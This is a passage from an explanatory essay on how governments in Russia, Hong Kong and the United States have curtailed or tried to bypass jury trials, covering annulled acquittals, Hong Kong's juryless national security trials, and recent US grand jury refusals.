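| 2025 | 81.5% |

Suppose each jury has a 20 per cent chance of acquitting, higher courts annul 81.5 per cent of acquittals, every annulled case goes to a new jury, and all convictions stand. A defendant's chance of a final acquittal is then 0.2 × 0.185 ÷ (1 − 0.2 × 0.815), or about 4.4 per cent, almost exactly the rate at which judges acquitted in contested cases in 2013. The 20 per cent chance is probably too low for later juries, because evidence that failed to convince one jury may well fail to convince another. But even if every later jury had a 50 per cent chance of acquitting, the final figure would be only about 6 per cent.

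Timoshin gave no matching figure for convictions, so the two rates cannot be compared, but it is hard to believe they are close. If courts annulled jury convictions at the same rate, they would be retrying about four in five of all jury cases, and Timoshin would have had no reason to single out acquittals. A badly chosen jury should cast as much doubt on a conviction as on an acquittal, but Svetlana Volodina, president of the Federal Chamber of Lawyers, complained in *Повышение окладов и сложная отмена оправдательных вердиктов* (2026), published in the government's own newspaper, Российская газета, that procedural breaches were becoming grounds for annulling acquittals in particular.

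Some annulments have led to better trials. In February 2009 a jury acquitted the men accused of helping to murder Anna Politkovskaya, an investigative journalist whom a gunman had shot in Moscow in 2006. The Supreme Court annulled the acquittals that June. Investigators then arrested the alleged gunman, a second jury collapsed in 2013 when too many jurors dropped out, and a third convicted five men in May 2014. Prosecutors' appeals also fail sometimes, as in September 2026, when the Supreme Court upheld a jury's acquittal, according to РИА Новости's *Верховный суд разъяснил пределы права защиты в суде с участием присяжных* (2026). But prosecutors who can expect to win four out of five appeals have little reason to accept a jury's verdict. An acquittal that usually leads to another trial is a much weaker veto than the one English jurors hold.

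### Pressure, and who gets to sit

Jurors also come under pressure while they sit. During the first Politkovskaya trial, the judge closed the courtroom, saying the jurors were unwilling to appear in front of reporters. One juror said on the radio that they had not asked for this, and the judge reopened the trial. Jurors rarely contradict a judge in public, so similar incidents may have gone unnoticed. The Supreme Court evidently thinks the problem is real, because the reform plan it presented in September 2026 includes heavier penalties for pressuring jurors (Кондратьева, 2026, *Верховный суд подготовил концепцию реформы судов присяжных в России*).

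A judge can also dissolve a whole panel before trial if its make-up suggests it could not be objective. *Collective Distrust of Jurors* (2026), a Russian law article, discusses how broadly judges may interpret the grounds for doing this, a question that reached the Constitutional Court in October 2025. The Supreme Court's plan would abolish this power.

Few people want to serve on juries. Courts may send out thousands of invitations to get 20 candidates, so those who serve are mostly people with the time or inclination to come. Some proposals at an October 2026 meeting of the Supreme Court's advisory council would change the mix of jurors further. Коммерсантъ's *Научно-консультативный совет при Верховном суде обсудил реформу суда присяжных* (2026) reports proposals to exclude dual nationals and people the state has labelled "foreign agents", a label it often gives to critics. Another proposal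 was to bring in jurors from other regions, much as deputies had proposed in 2008 to move terrorism trials.

### Terrorism charges and military courts

The right to a jury depends on the charge, so whoever chooses the charge also decides whether there can be a jury. It is difficult to prove that a prosecutor chose a terrorism charge to avoid a jury, since the charge also brings longer sentences. But the figures show that prosecutors use it far more often than they did.

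Parubets and D. (2026), in *Terrorism-Related Cases in Russia*, counted 2,078 people convicted under the terrorism articles of the criminal code in 2025, up from 1,021 the year before. Courts delivered 1,776 judgments in these cases, nearly three times the number of all jury trials. The total was the highest since the code took effect in the 1990s.

Only some of these defendants could have asked for a jury under the old rules. In 889 cases the charges included publicly justifying or calling for terrorism, often in online posts, and 588 people were convicted of that alone. Juries did not try this offence before 2008 either. But for 553 people the only terrorism conviction was for a terrorist act, and defendants on that charge could ask for a jury until the end of 2008. At least 630 of those convicted in 2025 were Ukrainian citizens, including prisoners of war, so the invasion of Ukraine explains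 much of the increase.

Since 2014 district military courts have tried terrorism cases, including those of civilians. Military courts can seat juries for some other crimes, so the 2008 law, not the move to military courts, removed juries from terrorism cases. The move concentrated the cases among a few judges. Two courts, the Southern District and the Second Western District, delivered more than 60 per cent of the terrorism judgments in 2025. Court records hid the names of two thirds of the people convicted. Parubets and D. mention only two cases that courts dismissed because they found no offence. With so few acquittals, the figures cannot show whether any defendant had a case that a jury might have accepted.

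Treason cases have grown too. Courts convicted at least 478 people of treason, espionage and related offences in 2025, some of whom also appear in the terrorism total. One of the related offences, confidential cooperation with a foreign state, dates from 2022, and defendants charged with it have no right to a jury.

### Four jurors and a judge

The Supreme Court's 2026 plan would change juries more than anything since 1993. Putin ordered a reform in March, after a meeting with his human rights council, and the court presented details in September and October. A professional judge and four jurors would decide the verdict together, with equal votes and the judge voting last. Courts would no longer be able to annul an acquittal over certain jury selection mistakes unless someone had objected before the verdict. The plan would also relax the rule that keeps jurors from hearing about legal questions,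 such as whether evidence is admissible.

The effect on acquittals would depend on which change mattered more. At present a conviction needs a majority of jurors, so three of the six in a district court are enough to acquit. On the new panel of one judge and four jurors, three jurors would have to vote to acquit if the judge voted to convict. If each juror independently had a 40 per cent chance of voting to acquit, the present jury would acquit 46 per cent of the time, and the new panel, with the judge voting to convict, 18 per cent.

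On the other hand, an acquittal by the new panel might be more likely to survive. If higher courts went on annulling 81.5 per cent of the present jury's acquittals, about 8 in 100 trials would end in an acquittal that stood, leaving retrials aside. The new panel's share would be higher if the courts annulled fewer than about half of its acquittals. The same judges who annul acquittals now would decide whether to annul the new panel's.

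The arithmetic leaves out the judge's influence on the other four, which is probably the larger effect. This is a mixed court, so the jurors would reach their verdict with a judge in the room, much as the Soviet lay members did. Alexander Kozlov, a judge at the Moscow regional court, was not worried about this influence, because the jurors would be four adults with their own opinions and experience. BFM.ru's *Меркачева* quotes Eva Merkacheva, a journalist who sits on the human rights council, predicting that the reform would destroy the jury as such. The plan would also give judges the influence over verdicts that they had complained of lacking. As of early December the plan had not become law.

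### The annexed regions

Defendants in the four Ukrainian regions that Russia annexed in 2022 and only partly controls cannot have a jury for any crime. A 2023 law set 1 January 2027 as the start date for jury trials there. РАПСИ's *Закон о переносе суда присяжных в новых регионах на 2030 год* (2026) reports that the Duma voted on 24 November 2026 to postpone this until 2030.

The Supreme Court had drafted the bill. The explanatory note in Верховный суд РФ's *О внесении в Государственную Думу Федерального Собрания Российской Федерации проекта федерального закона* (2026) gives its reasons in one sentence, citing organisational difficulties and the need to keep trial participants safe. Neither reason is absurd in a war zone. But the note has no figures and no account of what would have to change before 2030, so nothing in it would prevent another postponement.

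### The missing statistics

Until the spring of 2026, anyone could check many of these claims against the detailed statistics on Russian trials that the Supreme Court's administrative department published. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia Removes 2 Decades of Court Statistics From Public Access*, the department removed about two decades of them from its website in April, with a message that the information was "temporarily unavailable". It also missed its 20 April deadline for publishing figures for the second half of 2025.

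Journalists and rights groups had used the archive to follow prosecutions for treason and for criticising the army. It was also the obvious source for the number of jury convictions that higher courts annul. Without it, the public learns about jury trials mainly from figures that officials such as Timoshin choose to mention in speeches.

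## How did Hong Kong remove juries from national security trials?

Russia's parliament cut back jury trials itself, but Hong Kong's legislature never passed the law that took national security cases away from the city's juries. Hong Kong was a British colony until 1997, when it returned to Chinese rule under a promise that it would keep its own courts and civil liberties. Article 86 of the Basic Law, its constitution, requires it to maintain the principle of trial by jury previously practised there. Juries had sat in the city since 1845, according to the South China Morning Post's *Trials heard without jury should only be last resort*.

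In 2019 a plan to allow extradition to mainland China set off months of mass protests, some violent. Police arrested 10,279 people in connection with the protests, according to Radio Free Asia's *Hong Kong arrests 291 for endangering national security in past 4 years*. On 30 June 2020 the Standing Committee of China's national legislature adopted a National Security Law for Hong Kong, covering the offences of secession, subversion, terrorist activities and collusion with foreign forces.

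Entrenching jury trials in the Basic Law had protected them from Hong Kong's own lawmakers, who cannot amend it, but not from Beijing, which can.

### Articles 44 and 46

Under Article 46, the Secretary for Justice, the minister who heads Hong Kong's prosecutors, may certify that a national security case will be tried without a jury in the Court of First Instance, the High Court's trial division, which normally uses juries for serious crime. Three judges then try the case. The English text published by China Daily (2020) gives three grounds: protecting state secrets, the involvement of "foreign factors", and the personal safety of jurors and their families. It introduces them with "among others", so the Secretary can also rely on grounds the article does not mention.

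Hong Kong excludes juries by certificate, as Northern Ireland has since 2007, but its power to do so has no expiry date. It uses a panel of three judges, a safeguard that Northern Ireland lacks. Critics worry more about how the judges are chosen.

Under Article 44, the Chief Executive, who heads Hong Kong's government, designates the judges at each level who may hear national security cases. Each designation lasts a year. The Chief Executive may first consult the Chief Justice (Hong Kong government factsheet, 2023) and the Committee for Safeguarding National Security, which the Chief Executive chairs. Anyone who has said or done something that endangers national security cannot be designated.

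Officials reply that the Chief Executive only approves a pool of existing judges, and that the judiciary decides which of them sits on a case. This limits the Chief Executive's influence, but judges serve one-year terms in the pool and may fear not being reappointed. Nobody has shown that the Chief Executive ever dropped a judge over a verdict, but outsiders could not easily tell, because the government does not publish the list.

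Judges from the pool can also hear several national security cases, whereas a juror would serve in only one. Mr Justice Alex Lee rejected the first legal challenge to a certificate in 2021, then sat on the panels that tried the 47 democrats and the newspaper owner Jimmy Lai.

### The District Court

Even before 2020, Hong Kong's prosecutors could avoid a jury for many charges by choosing the District Court instead of the High Court, one level above it. The District Court has never had juries. A single judge hears each case and can impose up to seven years in prison. Most of the people accused of rioting in 2019 went to the District Court.

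Defendants have little say in which court tries them. Lily Chiang, a businesswoman charged with fraud, wanted a jury trial in the High Court, but in 2010 the Court of Final Appeal, the city's top court, refused to intervene. Its judges treated the choice of venue as a prosecutor's decision, which Article 63 of the Basic Law protects from interference.

Prosecutors who chose the District Court gave up any chance of a sentence above seven years. Article 46 now lets them seek life imprisonment in the High Court without having to persuade a jury.

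### The Tong Ying-kit case

On 1 July 2020, the day after the law was adopted, Tong Ying-kit rode a motorcycle carrying a protest flag into a group of police officers. He was the first person charged under the law, and he faced charges of terrorist activities and inciting secession. On 5 February 2021 the Secretary for Justice, Teresa Cheng, certified that he would be tried without a jury. The Hong Kong Department of Justice's summary of the first ruling, *Tong Ying Kit v Secretary for Justice*, gives this date.

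Cheng's certificate cited the safety of jurors and their families "and/or" a real risk that a jury trial might impair the administration of justice. The second ground is not among the three in Article 46, and its wording closely follows Northern Ireland's 2007 Act. Because of the "and/or", the certificate did not commit Cheng to the claim that jurors were in danger.

Tong's lawyers sought judicial review, in which a court examines whether an official acted lawfully. Their case had three steps:

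1. Article 86 of the Basic Law gave Tong a right to a jury in the Court of First Instance.
2. A certificate took that right away, so the courts should apply the principle of legality, under which judges assume that a law leaves basic rights alone unless its words clearly remove them.
3. Fair procedure therefore required Cheng to notify Tong, explain the reasons and hear his reply before deciding.

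Tong's barrister, Philip Dykes, argued that Cheng had done none of this, according to Apple Daily's *Prosecutors challenged to explain lack of jury* (2021). Lee refused permission for the challenge on 20 May. The Court of Appeal heard Tong's appeal on 15 June and dismissed it a week later, the day before the trial began. The department's summary of the appeal, also titled *Tong Ying Kit v Secretary for Justice*, sets out the judges' answers by paragraph.

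The judges relied on an earlier ruling that Hong Kong's courts cannot strike down any part of the National Security Law for conflicting with the Basic Law. They reasoned that even if Article 86 of the Basic Law did entrench a right to a jury, Article 46 of the National Security Law could override it. They also doubted that the right existed. The *Chiang* litigation had established that there was no absolute right to a jury in Hong Kong, and they considered it "open to debate" whether the High Court's usual practice gave a defendant any right to one.

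The judges reasoned that a jury is only one way to hold a fair trial. Neither the Basic Law nor Hong Kong's Bill of Rights mentions a jury as necessary for a fair trial, and international human rights treaties do not require one. Because threats to jurors or their families would damage the integrity of the trial, the judges considered a panel of three the only assured way to protect both sides. Tong had already accepted that the panel would give him a fair trial.

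This is the weakest part of the ruling. A frightened jury may well be unable to try a case fairly, but that supports the Secretary only if jurors really are in danger, and on the judges' own reading almost nobody may check whether they are. Unlike section 44 in England, Article 46 does not require anyone to prove the danger or to consider protecting the jury instead.

The judges treated the certificate as another prosecutorial decision, like the choice of venue in the *Chiang* case. Courts could intervene only for dishonesty, bad faith or exceptional circumstances. Tong had not alleged dishonesty or bad faith, and the loss of a jury was not exceptional by itself. Much the same limits apply in Northern Ireland.

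The judges also rejected any right to be heard beforehand. They reasoned that the Secretary might be relying on state secrets or confidential intelligence, some of it inadmissible as evidence, and that the decision was usually "impressionistic and instinctual". Lord Kerr had used almost the same language about the Northern Irish Director in the Hutchings case. Finally, the National Security Law requires timely trials, and the judges feared that challenges to certificates would delay or even derail them. Tong's challenge took less than five months from certificate to final ruling and did not delay his trial, though a stronger right of review might have led to longer hearings.

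The three trial judges convicted Tong on both counts in July 2021 and sentenced him to nine years. Much of the trial concerned what the slogan on his flag, "Liberate Hong Kong, revolution of our times", meant to people in the city, and academic experts disagreed. Chief Justice Vaughan's argument from local knowledge would have had some force, because a jury of nine Hong Kong residents would have known how the people around them used the slogan.

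### Convictions since 2020

The South China Morning Post's editorial on the certificate mentions hopes that the Secretary would rarely, if ever, use the power. Instead, juryless trials became the norm for the major High Court cases under the law.

In 2023 Chris Tang, the Secretary for Security, counted 71 convictions under the national security law, according to The Standard's *Only 71 people convicted under national security law in three years*. He took the small total as a sign that prosecutors were careful. Every case that had finished by then had ended in a conviction.

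The later totals below come from Hong Kong Free Press' *Hong Kong court denies bid for jury trial* (2021), Radio Free Asia, and 香港中通社's *香港國安法公佈實施6年以來394人涉危害國安被捕* (2026), a news agency report based on an article by China's Ministry of State Security.

| Date | Arrested | Prosecuted | Convicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | 107 | 57 | 0 |
| March 2024 | 291 | more than 170 | 112 |
| April 2026 | 394 | 208 | 180 |

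The official totals include sedition and other security offences as well as those in the 2020 law. Independent counts differ. ChinaFile's *Updates to Our Database of Arrests* (2024) lists 292 arrests by the end of January 2024 but only 71 convictions, perhaps because its researchers left out people who had pleaded guilty but had not yet been sentenced.

As of April 2026, 28 of the people charged had not been convicted. They included two democrats whom judges acquitted in 2024 and others who were still on trial. If those two were the only acquittals, the conviction rate in finished cases would be about 99 per cent, but the published figures do not separate acquittals from pending cases.

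A rate like that is less damning than it sounds, because guilty pleas count as convictions and many defendants plead guilty. They have a strong incentive to, since a guilty plea normally shortens the sentence and people often wait years in prison for a trial. The waits in prison are common because the law allows bail only if a judge has sufficient grounds to believe that the defendant will not go on endangering national security. Contested trials are a better test of the judges.

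In July 2020 pro-democracy parties held an unofficial primary to choose candidates for the legislature. Some participants planned to win a majority and vote down the government's budget, which under the Basic Law can eventually force the Chief Executive to resign. Prosecutors charged 47 people with conspiracy to commit subversion, and 31 pleaded guilty. On 30 May 2024 three judges convicted 14 of the other 16 and acquitted two, the barrister Lawrence Lau and the social worker Lee Yue-shun, because they could not be sure that either had joined the plan to block the budget.

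Few of the facts were in dispute. The judges had to decide whether using a legal power to block a budget could be subversion. They ruled that it could, because the result would have been "a constitutional crisis for Hong Kong" (DW's report on the verdict, *Hong Kong*). A jury that thought the prosecution wrong in principle could have acquitted all 16 defendants without giving a reason.

The two acquittals show that the panel looked at defendants separately, which counts in the system's favour. But they were less secure than a jury's would have been, because in 2023 Hong Kong's legislature had let prosecutors appeal on a point of law against acquittals by these panels. Prosecutors used this right against Lau. The convicted defendants appealed too, and in August 2026 the Court of Appeal let 11 of them take their case to the Court of Final Appeal, according to *In the courts* (biglychee, 2026),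 a post on a blog about the city's politics. The post also includes a warning that Beijing's Standing Committee can override the result by issuing an interpretation of the law.

Jimmy Lai founded *Apple Daily*, a newspaper that supported the protests and closed in 2021 after police froze its assets. His trial opened in December 2023 and took 156 days. The judges considered up to 2,220 exhibits and 14 prosecution witnesses, according to a statement by the Hong Kong Police Force. On 15 December 2025 they convicted Lai of conspiring to collude with foreign forces and to publish seditious articles, and gave their reasons in 855 pages. In February 2026 they sentenced him to 20 years.

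The Straits Times' *Hong Kong court hears government's bid to seize millions in assets* (2026) reports that the government then asked the court to seize more than HK$120 million of Lai's assets. Lai's lawyer argued that this would be an extra punishment, which the security law does not allow. On 1 December the judges put off their decision by up to six months, according to The News International's *Jimmy Lai asset seizure gets postponed* (2026).

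The Hong Kong Alliance used to hold the city's annual candlelight vigil for the victims of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. On 21 August 2026 the High Court convicted the group and two of its former leaders, Lee Cheuk-yan and Chow Hang-tung. A third former leader, Albert Ho, had pleaded guilty in January, according to a statement from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS, *Hong Kong*, 2026).

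Chow had won an earlier case in March 2025, when the Court of Final Appeal quashed the convictions of Chow and two other Alliance leaders (Front Line Defenders, *Chow Hang-tung convicted under Hong Kong National Security Law*). They had refused to give police information about the group, and prosecutors had blacked out much of the evidence meant to justify the demand. Senior judges were therefore willing to rule against the government in a national security case.

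Some defendants plead guilty and never contest the evidence. Joshua Wong, once a well-known teenage activist, pleaded guilty to conspiring to collude with foreign forces and was sentenced to ten years in prison in November 2026. He had been due for release in January from an earlier national security sentence, according to ABC News' *Joshua Wong appeals his 10-year prison term* (2026).

### Two bomb-plot juries

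Two other groups of defendants, accused of more violent crimes, did face juries. Prosecutors charged them under the United Nations (Anti-Terrorism Measures) Ordinance, which Hong Kong passed to carry out a Security Council resolution after the attacks of 11 September 2001, as Newsday explains. The alleged plots dated from the protests and the months just after, before the National Security Law existed.

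The first trial opened in April 2024 and lasted 81 days. Six men and a woman were charged over a plot to kill police officers with bombs in December 2019. ABC News' *Hong Kong court convicts 1 person and acquits 6 others* reports that on 29 August the nine jurors acquitted six of the seven of all charges. They convicted Lai Chun-pong (no relation to Jimmy Lai) only of an alternative charge, conspiring to cause explosions likely to endanger life.

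The Standard's *One guilty, six walk free after city's first anti-terrorism trial* reports that all nine jurors acquitted five of the men of the bombing conspiracy and of conspiring to murder police, but split 7–2 on the alternative charge. Seven jurors also voted to convict Lai Chun-pong, according to The Standard's *Jury finds one guilty in city's first anti-terrorism trial, six acquitted*. Seven of nine is the smallest majority that Hong Kong accepts, so three jurors can block a conviction or an acquittal.

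A second jury heard the case of eight people accused of planting or planning to plant bombs between November 2019 and March 2020. After 163 days, it acquitted five of them in 2025, according to TVB News' *Five of eight defendants acquitted in Hong Kong's terrorism case*. It convicted the other three only of an alternative charge of conspiring to cause an explosion. The Standard reports that the jurors cleared all seven people who faced the anti-terrorism bombing charge.

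Summaries of the first verdict differ on whether the jury acquitted six people or seven. The timeline in the UK government's *Six-monthly report on Hong Kong, 1 July to 31 December 2024* gives seven, which is correct for the charges under the anti-terrorism ordinance, but it leaves out the conviction on the alternative charge. It also lists another verdict for 29 August 2024, when a District Court judge sitting alone convicted two former editors of the news site *Stand News* of conspiring to publish seditious material.

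Together, the two juries acquitted 11 of 15 defendants on every charge. In the four juryless trials described above (Tong, the 47 democrats, Jimmy Lai and the Alliance), judges convicted 18 of the 20 people who contested the case. That difference should not be treated as the effect of the jury, because the cases were different. Several people involved in the first bomb plot had pleaded guilty, so its jury tried only defendants who disputed their part in it, and the question was largely who had known what. In most of the national security trials, the defendants' speeches, articles and votes were public, and the dispute was over whether these acts were crimes. The outcomes for defendants in the same case were also partly linked, so 15 people before two juries are much less evidence than 15 separate trials would be.

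The bomb-plot trials are better evidence about the reasons for removing juries. If jurors in Hong Kong were generally too frightened or too partisan to try cases arising from the protests, these two panels should have shown it. Instead, they heard months of evidence about plots to bomb police and public places, reached verdicts, and convicted four people. A panel determined to help the protest movement would probably not have convicted anyone, although the jurors gave no reasons, so the 11 acquittals could still be cited as a sign of bias. The first trial's defendants were also not well-known activists, so its jurors may have faced less pressure than a jury trying Jimmy Lai would have.

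### The Chief Executive's certificate

A future bomb-plot trial may not have a jury. On 8 June 2026 the government told legislators that it wanted a new regulation, and it brought the regulation into force on 9 June. Legislators formally received it on 10 June.

Under the new rule, the Chief Executive can turn any criminal case into a national security case by certifying that an act in it involves national security. The certificate can come before or during the proceedings, and it can cover acts from before 2020. No court may question the certificate. The procedural part of the National Security Law, which contains Articles 44 and 46, then applies, according to the official brief for the Hong Kong government's *Safeguarding National Security (Procedural Matters) Regulation* (2026). An alternative charge for the same act, like the one that produced all four bomb-plot convictions, also counts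 as a national security offence.

Even with the regulation, the Secretary for Justice would still have to sign an Article 46 certificate to remove a jury. But the Chief Executive's signature and the Secretary's could now be enough to take a case like the 2024 trial away from its jury. Courts have even less power to review the Chief Executive's signature than the Secretary's, which they can at least review for dishonesty or bad faith.

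Nothing in the brief indicates that the acquittals prompted the change. Officials called it a clarification, pointing out that the Court of Final Appeal had already read "offences endangering national security" to include offences under other laws. They also said it created no new crime or penalty and would affect only a small number of criminals. Simon Young, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, agreed that the main elements were already known, but he worried about "an unreviewable executive power to determine critical facts", possibly based on secret information that the defendant cannot contest. Eric Lai of the Georgetown Center for Asian Law thought the Chief Executive might use the power in fraud or money-laundering cases against dissidents. Both comments appear in ABC News' *Hong Kong proposes to let city leader decide what counts* (2026).

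Amnesty International's *Hong Kong* (2026) links the regulation to the earlier replacement of juries with judges approved by the Chief Executive. Maurellet (2026), a senior barrister, takes a milder view in *Power of Hong Kong's new national security regulation must be prudently deployed*, and asks the government to use the power consistently with the rights in the Basic Law.

### Partisan jurors and prosecutors' certificates

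Hong Kong's officials have a reasonable case that their critics hold them to a higher standard than Britain. According to RTHK (2026), Paul Lam, the current Secretary for Justice, said that many common law countries let the executive decide whether a crime involves national security. In a letter to *The Japan Times*, the Hong Kong government (2026) made the same point about courts in Britain and the United States, and added that judges still decide guilt independently. On juries, the comparison with Britain is fair to the extent that a prosecutor also issues Northern Ireland's certificates. Hong Kong's judges also publish long reasons for their verdicts, which lawyers can challenge on appeal.

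The argument about partisanship is stronger than the one about fear. In the district elections of November 2019, pro-democracy candidates won about 57 per cent of the vote. If jurors were drawn at random from those voters, a panel of nine would include at least three supporters of the democrats, enough to block a conviction, about 96 per cent of the time. This is only a rough guide, because real jurors would not decide on politics alone and must be residents with a certain level of education. Still, the government had good reason to expect that juries would often fail to convict in a case like that of the 47 democrats.

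Whether that would have been a failure of the jury depends on what juries are for. Lord Kerr worried that jurors in Northern Ireland might convict or acquit people because of their community. In the case of the 47, jurors might have refused to treat a plan to vote down a budget as a crime, which is the kind of jury equity the English public welcomed in the Ponting case. The government can fairly answer that a law is not much use if half the city will never enforce it. Its opponents can reply that a criminal law with so little public support ought to be hard to enforce. Partisanship is also a worry with judges whom one side of the dispute has approved, even if each tries to be impartial.

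A separate problem is that the Secretary for Justice, who signs the certificate, also runs the prosecution, so one side in the trial decides whether the other gets a jury. Northern Ireland has the same defect, but its Director of Public Prosecutions is not a minister and has refused some police and prosecution requests. Hong Kong's Secretary is a member of the government and sits on the Committee for Safeguarding National Security, which the Chief Executive may consult about which judges to designate.

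In theory a court could still set aside a certificate signed in bad faith. Tong's lawyers never alleged bad faith, and they could hardly have found evidence of it because they had no right to see the material behind Cheng's decision.

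## When have attempts to get round juries failed?

Governments in Northern Ireland, Russia and Hong Kong got the juryless trials they wanted, and the courts let them keep the power to hold them. Similar attempts elsewhere have failed or only partly succeeded. In the United States, the Constitution protects jury trial and is very hard to change. In England and Scotland, an ordinary Act could end jury trial, but juries have survived because enough legislators and lawyers objected when ministers tried to cut them back.

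### The vice-admiralty courts

In the vice-admiralty courts of Britain's American colonies, a judge decided disputes about ships and cargoes without a jury. From 1696 these courts could also hear customs cases, which suited customs officers because colonial juries often sided with merchants accused of smuggling.

In the 1760s the British Parliament began to rely much more on these courts. The Sugar Act of 1764 let customs officers take a case to a vice-admiralty court anywhere in the colonies, including a new one in Halifax, Nova Scotia. A Boston merchant might therefore have to travel hundreds of miles to reclaim a seized cargo, and had to prove the goods were legal. The Stamp Act of 1765, which taxed newspapers, contracts and other papers, let officials sue in the same courts over a tax that had nothing to do with the sea.

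Delegates from nine colonies met in New York that October and called jury trial "the inherent and invaluable right" of every British subject in the colonies. Parliament repealed the Stamp Act in 1766 but kept the vice-admiralty courts. In 1768 officials seized a ship belonging to John Hancock, a rich Boston merchant, and then sued him in one of them for about £9,000 in penalties. His lawyer, the future president John Adams, complained that someone accused of the same thing in Britain would have had a jury. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1769.

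The Declaration of Independence lists the loss of jury trial among the king's offences. Carl Ubbelohde, who wrote a history of the vice-admiralty courts, thought the courts were only a minor cause of the Revolution, but they help to explain why the Constitution is so specific about juries. Article III requires a jury for all crimes except impeachment and a trial in the state where the crime was committed, which rules out anything like the Halifax court. The Sixth Amendment, added in 1791, repeats the guarantee, and the Fifth requires a grand jury to approve serious federal charges. Removing any of these protections would take two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states.

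The new government still used some courts without juries. In 1789 the first Congress gave federal judges, sitting as admiralty courts, the power to decide customs seizures on navigable waters. The colonists had complained about this same kind of case, but in 1796 the Supreme Court accepted the arrangement because seizing a cargo was not a criminal prosecution.

### Milligan and Quirin

In October 1864, during the American Civil War, soldiers arrested Lambdin Milligan, a lawyer who opposed the war, at his home in Indiana. The army accused him of plotting to free Confederate prisoners and seize weapons. Indiana was loyal to the Union and its courts were working normally, but the army tried him before a military commission, a panel of officers, which sentenced him to hang. A federal grand jury met in Indianapolis soon afterwards and went home without indicting him.

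In *Ex parte Milligan* (1866), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the military commission had no power to try Milligan, but they split five to four on why. Justice David Davis wrote for the five that the military may not try civilians where the ordinary courts are open, and that the federal court in Indiana "needed no bayonets to protect it". The other four thought that Congress could have authorised such trials in wartime but had not done so, which meant that the right to a jury in wartime depended on Congress.

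The Court ruled only after the war had been over for a year, and Davis admitted that wartime feelings had been too strong for calm discussion of the question. By then Milligan had spent about 18 months in custody. When he later sued the officers responsible, a jury found in his favour and awarded him five dollars.

*Ex parte Quirin* (1942) allowed much more. That June, German submarines landed eight men in New York and Florida with explosives and orders to sabotage American factories and railways. One of them, George Dasch, turned himself in to the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which caught the rest. President Franklin Roosevelt set up a military commission of seven generals to try them in secret. A public trial would have revealed that the FBI owed its success to Dasch. The men had not yet sabotaged anything, so an ordinary court probably could not have sentenced them to death.

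The Supreme Court heard the case while the commission was still sitting and upheld the commission's power the day after the hearing ended. Six of the men were executed about a week later. The court did not publish its full reasons until October. It held that the constitutional right to a jury had never covered enemy fighters who cross the lines out of uniform to commit hostile acts, even if they are American citizens and the civilian courts are open. It said Milligan's case was different because he was a civilian who had never belonged to the enemy's armed forces.

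Together the two cases allow an exception based on who the defendant is. The exception is narrow if judges check that the defendant really was an enemy fighter. That check was easy in *Quirin* because the men did not deny arriving by submarine. It would be much harder if the government's evidence were secret or the enemy were not a regular army. In 1946, after that war had also ended, the court returned to the stricter approach and ruled that the army had been wrong to try civilians in Hawaii under martial law.

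After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush relied on *Quirin* to create military commissions for foreign terrorism suspects. The Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that these commissions were illegal under existing law, and Congress changed the law within months. But military commissions have not replaced juries for ordinary crime, or for most terrorism cases inside the United States. American civilians charged with terrorism still have a right to a jury, which Russians facing similar charges have not had since 2009.

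### Grand juries in 2025 and 2026

A federal grand jury consists of 16 to 23 members of the public. It meets in private, usually hears only from prosecutors, and approves a charge if at least 12 members find probable cause to believe the person committed the crime. This is a low standard, so refusals are normally very rare. In fiscal year 2010, federal prosecutors pursued about 162,000 cases, and grand juries refused to indict in 11.

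In 2025, refusals became common in cases connected to President Donald Trump's immigration raids, the federal policing of Washington, and Trump's political opponents. The table gives five of the best-known examples.

| Accused | Accusation | Refusals | What prosecutors did next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sidney Reid | Assaulting an FBI agent during an immigration arrest | 3 | Charged a misdemeanour | Trial jury acquitted, October 2025 |
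| Sean Dunn | Throwing a sandwich at a border officer | 1 | Charged a misdemeanour | Trial jury acquitted, November 2025 |
| Kevontae Stewart | Possessing a gun illegally | 1 | Went to a local grand jury | Indicted |
| Letitia James | Misleading a mortgage lender | 2 | Asked a second grand jury in another city | Not indicted again in 2025 |
| Six Democratic members of Congress | Telling troops in a video that they could refuse illegal orders | 1 | No immediate new charge | Not indicted in February 2026 |

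These five matters produced eight refusals. The pattern extended beyond Washington. In July 2025 the Los Angeles Times reported that federal prosecutors in Los Angeles had filed felony cases against at least 38 people over protests and immigration raids, but had obtained only seven indictments. They had dropped or reduced many of the other cases, so the figures don't show how often grand juries refused.

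James, the attorney general of New York, had won a civil fraud case against Trump. A grand jury indicted her in October 2025, but a judge threw the case out in November because the prosecutor, Lindsey Halligan, had been unlawfully appointed. The same ruling ended a case against James Comey, a former FBI director whom Trump had fired. In early December, prosecutors asked a new grand jury in Norfolk, Virginia, to charge Letitia James again. When it refused, they went to another in Alexandria, which also refused a week later.

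Unlike an acquittal, a grand jury's refusal to indict is not final. Justice Department policy lets prosecutors try again with only the approval of the district's chief federal prosecutor. If each grand jury has a 50 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others, a prosecutor who may try three times will get an indictment 87.5 per cent of the time. Three refusals in a row, as in Reid's case, therefore suggest that most people would have refused after hearing the evidence.

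Prosecutors can also avoid a grand jury by reducing the charge to a misdemeanour, since the Constitution requires a grand jury only for serious crimes. Reid and Dunn still had trial juries, because their new charges carried up to a year in jail and the right to a jury applies to any offence with a maximum above six months. Prosecutors could have avoided both kinds of jury by charging an offence with a maximum of six months or less, but any sentence would then have been short.

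Prosecutors used a third method in Stewart's case. After a federal grand jury refused to indict, they obtained a federal indictment from a grand jury of Washington's local court. A magistrate judge would not accept the indictment, but the chief judge of the federal court, James Boasberg, ruled in November 2025 that the law allowed it. The local grand jurors live in the same city as the federal ones, so the main advantage for prosecutors was a second try with different jurors.

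English prosecutors used a similar tactic in 1681, when grand juries were refusing to charge Charles II's Whig opponents. A London grand jury refused to indict Stephen College, a carpenter and Whig campaigner, for treason, so the government moved the case to Oxford. One jury there indicted him, another convicted him, and he was hanged.

Jeanine Pirro, the chief federal prosecutor in Washington, complained that many jurors lived in the city's better areas and did not see its crime. About 90 per cent of the city's voters chose Trump's opponent in 2024, so political bias is possible. Political bias is a much weaker explanation for the refusals in Virginia, where grand juries draw on a politically mixed population. The acquittals of Reid and Dunn are some evidence that the grand juries judged the cases sensibly. But grand jurors deliberate in secret, so nobody can tell how much the refusals reflected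 their view of the evidence and how much their view of the government.

### Guilty pleas

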